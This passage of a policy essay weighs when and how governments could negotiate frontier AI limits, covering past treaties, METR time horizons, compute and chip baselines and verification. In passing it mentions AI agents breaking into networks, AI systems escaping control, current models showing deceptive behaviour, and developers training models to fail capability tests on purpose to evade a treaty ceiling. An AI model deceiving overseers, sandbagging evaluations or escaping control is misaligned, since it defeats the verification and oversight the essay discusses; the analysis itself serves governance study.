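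| COVID-19, 2020 | Every major power, with bitter disputes over blame | WHO, with no power to enforce | A treaty that is still not open for signature |
| AI agents, 2026 | Some companies and public bodies | Safety institutes, but no agreed crisis procedure | A US-China dialogue and a promised warning channel |

Five selected cases can't prove a rule, and the right institution is easy to identify after a success. The conditions can still help governments prepare. Although governments can't choose who will be harmed, they can draft texts and give institutions clear powers in advance.

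Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in separable parts, so that governments can use only those that fit the crisis. They also recommend agreeing on red lines that would trigger specific responses, such as shutting down a model. They propose formal emergency roles for national AI safety institutes and continuing private contact between officials and experts in rival countries. They cite the limits on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, as an example to follow. American officials had a full draft years before governments adopted the limits in Kigali in 2016. This example supports preparing texts in advance, but it also shows that a text can succeed without a disaster.

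Their plan is that governments should settle a treaty's main obligations in the first draft and leave enforcement and cost-sharing until later, but enforcement is a large part of the dispute in the frontier AI talks. A draft without it would save some time in a crisis, but the United States and China would still have to settle the inspections question under pressure.

### Can a text come too early?

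The policy writer Anton Leicht is more sceptical of detailed plans. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that treaties and institutions designed before the most powerful systems arrive are almost bound to fail, because governments disagree about how important AI will be and each will change its mind as the technology develops. If talks begin with fake videos and copyright but end with weapons, the early compromises will lose their value, and senior politicians will reopen what junior officials had settled.

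His example is the EU's AI Act. It began as a technical law on product safety, but once AI became a major economic issue, ministers and heads of government took an interest. They revised its structure and nearly abandoned it. The example also supports the other side, because the EU did pass the law, and the early draft gave negotiators a text to work from even though it needed heavy changes.

Leicht expects many small opportunities, each created by one urgent problem. He recommends preparing short proposals in advance that leaders could adopt separately at an emergency summit. Each proposal should use the language of the field it affects, such as labour or security policy. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia, though he acknowledges that the deal did not last.

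The disagreement with Chatham House is therefore about how much to write down. Chernobyl is evidence for Leicht's short texts, since the reporting guidelines covered one kind of event and closely fitted the accident. A longer draft would be more useful for subjects such as training limits, where leaders would struggle to write definitions and inspection rules quickly. But it would also be more likely to go out of date before anyone needed it.

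Crises can also produce bad rules. Leicht points to the Treaty of Versailles, which leaders negotiated while voters wanted to punish Germany, ignoring much expert advice. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a closer parallel, because a text already existed. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It acted faster because it could take several provisions from a 1999 convention, but only a handful of countries had ratified that convention, so fifteen governments were imposing duties on all the others. They also did not define terrorism, which left governments free to use the new laws against their political opponents.

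In an AI crisis, the government with the leading laboratories would have most of the information and probably the most complete draft agreement. It could, for example, propose strict controls on freely downloadable models while exempting its own companies' systems. Countries without laboratories would have a better chance of resisting one-sided terms if they had discussed draft agreements before the crisis.

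### The break-ins of 2026

The events of 2026 are a first, partial test of the crisis argument. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a safety exercise. That attack and the intrusion into the Australian portal showed that a danger many politicians had considered hypothetical could affect real organisations. By September, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development.

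The international response was limited to talks between Washington and Beijing and a promise of a channel for warning each other of incidents. The break-ins did little to bring about the talks, because China had announced them in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins may well have influenced the promise, which came after the attack and addresses the same kind of danger, but neither government has published evidence that they did.

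This result fits the conditions Wilkinson and colleagues set out, and it doesn't refute them, because they had in mind a far more damaging event. The cause was fairly clear, but the best-known victims were an American company and an Australian public service, so Beijing had less reason to treat the danger as its own. No institution had the authority to propose common measures.

It also fits Zartman's first condition. The two powers do not yet meet that condition because, as McGuire's account of their confidence suggests, neither sees the race as a stalemate. The break-ins made the race look more dangerous but not unwinnable. A serious accident might not make it look unwinnable either. If American AI agents crippled a Chinese port, Beijing might conclude that it needed stronger systems of its own, which would be the kind of resistance to pain that Zartman describes.

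As after Chernobyl, governments turned first to warnings, the least demanding measure available. In 1986 the experts in Vienna had a list of what to report and to whom, but when American and Chinese officials announced a channel in 2026, they still had to work out both. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. That is a sensible start, but it will not produce a list of what to report and to whom unless somebody is asked to write one.

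### Waiting with a text ready

A government can wait passively, by leaving the talks and hoping for better conditions, as Moscow did at the end of 1983, or it can use the time to prepare. Chester Crocker, who spent most of the 1980s mediating between Angola, Cuba and South Africa, insisted that mediators shouldn't walk away because a conflict was not yet ripe for settlement. Zartman lists Crocker's advice for mediators in the meantime, which was to stay in contact with every side, establish some basic principles, offer new ideas and avoid getting stuck in details too early.

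Preparation matters most when the opportunity is short. Suppose a crisis holds leaders' attention for six months. Negotiators who need nine months to write an agreement will miss the chance. If they start with a draft that needs two months of revision, they will have four months left to bargain over the hard points.

For frontier AI, the most useful text to prepare now would be a short standard notice for incidents in which an AI system escapes control or enters a foreign network, equivalent to the IAEA's 1985 guidelines. Safety institutes could write it with Chinese researchers and test it in exercises without waiting for a treaty. A second text could set out how governments would temporarily halt a system after a serious accident, who would confirm that it had stopped and what would allow it to restart. This would be harder to agree on, and governments would probably need to revise it often.

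A government can also use a prepared text as an excuse, claiming to be ready while avoiding every decision. Those who advise waiting should therefore say what change they expect and when they will reconsider. A government knows when an election is due or a leader's term ends, as Yakovlev recognised in his memo. If it waits for a crisis instead, it cannot know when one will come, and it accepts that people will be harmed before it acts. Delay has caused other problems too, as when weapons designers added warheads to missiles while negotiators were limiting launchers.

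## How does the speed of AI development change the cost of waiting?

The faster AI develops, the greater the risk that a postponed treaty will be worth less by the time governments sign it. An Associated Press report on the Geneva talks about autonomous weapons, carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the American laboratory Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

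### How long past talks took

Seven past agreements took between five months and twelve years.

| Agreement | Start | Signed or adopted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 58 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 30 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 73 |
| Montreal Protocol, after the Vienna Convention | March 1985 | September 1987 | 30 |
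| Nuclear accident conventions, after Chernobyl | April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | December 1997 | 14 |
| Customs agreement, from the launch of the Doha Round | November 2001 | December 2013 | 145 |

The median negotiation in the table took 30 months. That figure makes diplomacy look faster than it is, because the table includes only talks that produced an agreement. The fastest talks, in 1986, also started from guidelines written before the accident.

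OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 32 months later. The time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, rose about ninety-fold in that time.

### What the time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve has the form

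*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*],

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative *k* of 1, a model has an even chance on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour one.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In February it added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how this result made its author's recent guess, that the best model at the end of 2026 would reach 24 hours, look too low. By February, reaching 24 hours required only one more doubling.

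The 12-hour figure is among the last that the January set of tasks could support. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the plausible range ran from about three hours to twelve. In November METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

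A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half, because METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

### Two years at three speeds

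In METR's January data, the horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days, or about seven months, counting from 2019, but 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The states that extended the autonomous-weapons talks to 2028 gave themselves two more years, which the table uses only as a measure of diplomatic time.

| Doubling time | Models counted | Growth in two years | A 12-hour horizon would become |
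|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | From 2019 | About 11-fold | 3 weeks of full-time work |
| 4 months | From 2023 (131 days, rounded down) | 64-fold | 19 weeks |
| 89 days | From 2024 | About 290-fold | 87 weeks |

These figures are extrapolations, and small changes in the doubling time change them substantially. Without rounding, the middle row would show 48-fold growth instead of 64-fold. METR's margin of error for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold.

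Time horizons don't measure danger either, because the harm a model can do also depends on who has access to it, what safeguards its developer has added and what it is connected to. They are especially uninformative about the weapons discussed in Geneva, since a cheap drone that picks its own targets doesn't need to be able to complete long software projects.

Statisticians have also questioned how to interpret the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, and later doublings may represent more progress than earlier ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed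 for errors in the human completion times. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any single horizon, at least for tasks of this kind.

### Why progress may be slower than the chart suggests

AI does worse on the untidy work inside companies than METR-style projections imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares those projections with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research tasks. He estimates that the length of task AI can complete with an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the projections are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than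 the projections implied.

OpenAI's data look less reassuring at lower success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours by October. At these low success rates, the length of task the agents could complete more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The more reassuring results at higher success rates can also be right, and they matter to an employer who wants work to succeed four times in five, but an attacker who can try a hundred times may accept a success rate of one in four.

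Models are also weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Developers train models largely through reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding answers that a computer can check. This method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

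The fast pace since 2024 may also depend on spending on reinforcement learning, which cannot keep growing as quickly. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. After that, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budgets themselves.

However, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR studied Anthropic from the inside and found that its models had been improving about twice as fast as in previous years, and that AI's own help with the research may account for about 80% of the acceleration. If that continues, forecasts based on past doubling times will be too slow. But outsiders can't check the finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic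 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

A negotiator can't settle this dispute and doesn't have to, because a good plan doesn't depend on horizons doubling every 89 days or on their growth stopping.

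### A rule for signing or waiting

The following rule is an illustration, not a way to calculate the answer. Let *P* be the value of the partial deal on offer, *F* the value of a full treaty if states signed it today, and *d* the share of *F* that will be left by the time they can actually sign one. The chance of a full treaty later is *q* if they sign nothing now and *r* if they sign the partial deal. The chance *r* may be lower than *q* because the partial deal relieves the pressure for more, as the 1963 test ban may have done.

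Waiting is then worth *qdF*. If the values of the two agreements simply add up, signing is worth *P* + *rdF*, so a government should sign when

*P* > (*q* − *r*)*dF*.

The table uses *F* = 10, *q* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1.

| Pace of AI | *P* | *d* | Value of signing | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Wait |
| Fast | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Sign |
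| Fast, and the partial deal dates too | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Wait |

Fast AI progress favours signing a partial deal only when that deal keeps its value better than the full treaty would. People who want a quick deal usually have the second row in mind, where fast progress makes the future treaty worth less, so there is less to wait for. But the same progress can also make the partial deal obsolete, which weakens the case for signing. Between the first row and the third, faster progress halves the value of both agreements, so the choice doesn't change.

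Some partial deals should stay useful as AI develops. A duty to warn another government that an AI agent has entered its networks will be as useful in 2028 as it is now, and probably more so. An exchange of specific tests will go out of date sooner, because models could outgrow the tests within a year. A limit on training computation also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation.

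The result depends heavily on *q* and *r*, which nobody can measure. In the first row, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.2 makes signing the better choice. The growth of the time horizon also can't substitute for *d*. A treaty doesn't fall to a sixty-fourth of its value when the horizon grows 64-fold, and one that banned AI from launching nuclear weapons might lose almost no value.

### What a delay can improve

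In the rule, *d* can also be above 1, if a later treaty would be better than one that states could write today. This may have been true in 2023. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown that year would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show such behaviour and are worth studying. A treaty written in 2023 would have rested mostly on guesses about what would go wrong.

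Better tools for checking compliance would help even more, because much of the dispute between Washington and Beijing is about inspection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. One of the most promising is a tamper-proof processor attached to each AI chip, which could confirm that the chip is doing only the work its owner has declared, without revealing the details. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

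Two years after they wrote that, governments still have no agreed way to tell what a foreign data centre is computing. Developing the tools to do so takes research, so a government that justifies delay by pointing to better verification should be funding that research. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras if governments let them in.

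### What a delay can make worse

Verification is also becoming harder. Developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run in secret. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones. Better algorithms also let a violator get the same result with fewer chips.

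Limits on a technology are harder to accept once it has been deployed. Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups want rules on autonomous weapons before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, the Los Angeles Times reports. Activists say that drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Armies that have trained with such a weapon and built tactics around it will resist losing it more than armies that have only ordered it.

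OpenAI's researchers have come to rely on AI agents in their own work. When the company asked them what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. A rule against using advanced models for AI research would have had little effect on their work two years ago, but would now disrupt much of it.

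More states may also become able to train frontier AI systems. Two governments control most of the computing power today, so few signatures are indispensable. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that a system of checks has to include. If five or six countries could train frontier systems, each would need assurance about all the others, and any one could refuse to sign.

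The losses from delay therefore tend to arrive by themselves, while most of the gains depend on somebody working for them.

### Slowing development to gain time

Negotiators could also try to change the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing improvements in AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get much the same access to AI companies as employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with China.

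The heads of rival companies welcomed the idea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Trump rejected a slowdown, as did the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold China back and protect an American monopoly. Amodei made the plan easy to read that way, because he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down.

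*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, turned the proposal into principles for legislation. The most concrete is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates how much time such measures would gain. In the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland stresses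 that these estimates are very uncertain, and the model assumes the rapid self-improvement that Naam doubts.

Two months is far less than the 30 months that a typical agreement in the first table took. It could be enough to revise an existing text, as diplomats did after Chernobyl, but not to negotiate one from scratch. Even Amodei's extra year or two would be shorter than most of those negotiations. A longer slowdown would raise *d* in the rule above, which could make it reasonable to hold out for a full treaty.

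Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume under this plan, as slowly as they could without losing.

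A one-sided American pause would be a credible signal because it would require a sacrifice, but it would also weaken the American position. Each month of the pause would let Chinese laboratories catch up and improve Beijing's position if the talks fail. Beijing would then have a reason to prolong the talks, unless it feared the technology more than it wanted to win. A pause with a published end date, which both governments could extend together, would limit that incentive.

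Somebody also has to confirm any slowdown, and Amodei relies on the outside evaluators for this. In its work at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic withheld most of the strongest evidence to avoid helping competitors. So Chinese officials would have to trust an American nonprofit's conclusions about an American company, and they would probably want to choose their own evaluators.

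## What can an agreement limit when there is no fixed baseline?

Even an evaluator whom Washington and Beijing both trusted would need to know what to measure and from what starting point. Negotiators call the starting quantity or date a baseline. The Montreal Protocol, for example, set cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals relative to each country's 1986 level. Once that level was settled, a government knew what a 50% cut would require and could compare its burden with its neighbours'. It could later judge from production records whether they had complied.

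The Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline stayed useful because a tonne of CFCs did as much damage ten years later as it had in 1986. AI has no comparable unit, because a training run of the same size can produce a much stronger system two years later. A limit that looks strict when governments sign it may therefore soon restrain very little.

### Battleships and cruisers

In the negotiations for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the leading navies stop building battleships and keep roughly their existing relative strengths. The governments first had to agree on what those strengths were. American experts counted an unfinished ship in proportion to the work done on it, which gave Japan about 60% of American strength. Japan wanted 70%. The United States and Japan also disagreed about whether the battleship *Mutsu* was complete, which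 would save it from scrapping. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands.

The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Navies had weighed their ships in different ways, so the negotiators defined a "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or spare boiler water. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the treaty also listed by name the ships each navy had to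 scrap.

The rules for smaller warships were much looser. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. The naval powers soon began building cruisers at or near these size and gun limits. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed, partly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, they and Japan agreed to limit heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

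The 1922 baseline worked well for battleships, which took years to build in yards that foreigners could watch. The weight limit on cruisers was harder to enforce because countries could not weigh each other's ships, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded it.

### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in central Europe. NATO wanted to limit each side to about 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact had more troops, so it would have had to make larger cuts. It preferred that both sides cut by the same number or the same percentage, which would have preserved its lead.

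In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported that it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO's estimate was about 150,000 higher. Under a common ceiling of 700,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own count and about 255,000 by NATO's. The two sides also disagreed about whom to count, since soldiers in the East did some jobs that civilians did in the West. NATO saw no point in checking cuts from a starting figure it believed to be false.

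The dispute over numbers held up the talks for years. In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed figures and proposed a small first withdrawal of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

New talks began the following month and produced a treaty in November 1990. The negotiators counted tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons instead of soldiers, and set equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks for each alliance. Tanks are easier to count than soldiers, and equal ceilings meant the two sides did not have to agree on past totals before setting a limit. The change of unit only partly explains the agreement, because Gorbachev had already announced large unilateral cuts. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

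### Training compute

Most proposals for limiting frontier AI start with training compute, the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need data centers that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and FLOP is a common unit of measurement. But regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report.

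Training compute loses its meaning as developers find better algorithms and better data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on a standard exam for AI models than GPT-3, released in 2020, although the two took about the same amount of compute to train. If efficiency rises *g*-fold a year, a result that once took *C* calculations will take

*C* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. At threefold a year, what took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. At sixfold, it takes about 2.8 × 10²³. The last column of the table gives the time until a developer could get the same result with a tenth of the original compute.

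| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP | Months until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 |
| 50-fold | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 7 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The published estimates it reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the higher estimates, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every two months. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few models to compare. Most estimates also leave out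 much of the progress that comes from further training after the main run.

Efficiency gains may also depend on run size. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern model design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in very small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this pattern holds for frontier systems, a limit on run size would also slow the efficiency gains that make the limit less effective. But the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a run of 10²³ FLOP, so they are weak evidence about frontier systems.

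A developer can also copy abilities from a stronger model by training a smaller one on its answers, a method known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. A limit on training compute would not restrict this method. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting text from American systems, which is the kind of data used for distillation.

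Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving even under a ceiling set below the size of current training runs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that governments would find it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms. Governments would also struggle to undo a violation, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a developer can copy the finished model and run it on a few. A state that exceeds its quota under a missile treaty can destroy the extra missiles in front of inspectors, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

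A common ceiling on training compute, set at the size of today's largest runs, would help the follower, which could scale up to the ceiling while the leader could not make its runs any larger. The leader would keep the models it had already trained. From then on, the advantage would go to whichever side could get more out of the same compute.

### The numbers in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley argues that governments should halt progress towards AI far more capable than any human. In 2025 its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the text of a treaty to do so, with these limits:

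- Developers may not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- Above 10²² FLOP, they must report a training run in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Owners must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored site.

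Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and it left some room for later gains in efficiency. The limit was slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier at the time, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

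The chip limit helps enforce the compute limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a prohibited model. Existing models have a separate limit because 50 to 100 of them had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so no treaty could recall them.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. If efficiency triples each year, the rate they use, then after 25 months developers could stay under the ceiling and match what had previously taken 10²⁵ FLOP. They therefore also want governments to ban research into better training methods, in effect trying to stabilize what a given amount of computing can achieve. A research ban would be harder to accept than a limit on computing, and they acknowledge that governments do not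 yet have the political will for either.

### Chips and data centres

Governments could instead limit computing hardware. The H100-equivalent already provides a common unit, expressing other chips' speed relative to Nvidia's H100, much as standard displacement let navies compare different ships.

Large data centres are fairly easy to see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and data on Huawei's chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite hard to find.

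A count of chips is more stable than a count of calculations in a single run, but the baseline date would matter a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter doubles every nine months. A government that expects to build quickly therefore gains from a later date and has a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the count.

The H100-equivalent also leaves out some of what makes a chip useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and the links between chips, which matter more for running a model than a count of calculations suggests. A treaty that limited only calculations per second would leave developers free to improve memory and the links between chips.

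A freeze on chips would favour the United States, which had about five times China's capacity in 2025 by the Epoch estimate given earlier. That is a much wider gap than the 5 to 3 ratio the Japanese navy resented. China could not quickly close it with domestically made chips. In an analysis of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI estimates that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. But China also uses Nvidia chips and rents computing power abroad, so Huawei's output understates what its developers can use.

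### Measured capability

A limit on what AI systems can do would come closest to the dangers that worry governments. Outsiders can score a model on a set of problems or estimate its time horizon, but they would need to be sure they were testing the same model the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test and the model in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

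A treaty would also change the reasons for cheating. Companies now want high scores and may train their models for particular tests. Under a ceiling on scores, a developer could train its model to fail tests on purpose, and evaluators have much less practice at catching that.

Fixed tests also become too easy within a few years. When MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 got 44% right. By March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to the estimated 90% for human experts. GPQA, a harder set of science questions, came out in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 39%. Ten months later OpenAI's o1 scored about 77% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with about 70% for specialists with doctorates recruited by OpenAI. Once the best models all score near the top, a test can no longer separate them, so negotiators who had defined a limit as a score on that test would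 have to start again.

Researchers combine many tests to get around this, but the scale can change. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised the method behind its index of AI capabilities, so a treaty that used the index would have to specify a version. That month Epoch also tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its index, met the standard it sets for employees. A high score may therefore be a poor measure of the ability that a government wants to limit.

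The same index is the best available measure of the gap between the two countries' models. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, while the United States would keep a large lead in total computing power. Epoch's index does not show that China has caught up, but both sources describe a much smaller gap in models than in chips.

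If governments set a common ceiling at the level of the best current model, a follower seven months behind could reach it in less than a year, while the leader gained nothing. Freezing each side at its current level would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to accept.

### What developers do

An agreement could also regulate conduct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of requiring developers to test how much a new frontier model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, developers would have to reduce it and test again before releasing the model widely.

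Outsiders can observe some of this directly, such as whether a company published test results before a release. To check the rest, they would need records, interviews with staff or access to the model. A rule of this kind stays relevant longer than a numerical limit, because "test before release" means the same in 2028 as in 2026. But a company can follow the procedure without learning much from it. Baker and colleagues note that proving a developer followed a technical rule does not show that the rule reduced the danger.

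Limits on research are also conduct rules, but they are much harder to write. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automated reviews of the code running on declared chips, to confirm that it uses only known algorithms or is unrelated to frontier AI. Developers could disguise their code to fool the reviewer. They could also improve a model through better training data, and negotiators may struggle to define which improvements to prohibit.

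Testing duties could burden the two sides differently, even though they look even-handed because neither side has to give up any of what it already owns. Chinese developers who publish their models' weights would have to find problems before release, because they cannot take the weights back afterward. A research ban would probably hurt China more, because it is short of chips and so depends more on using them efficiently.

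### Why leader and follower prefer different baselines

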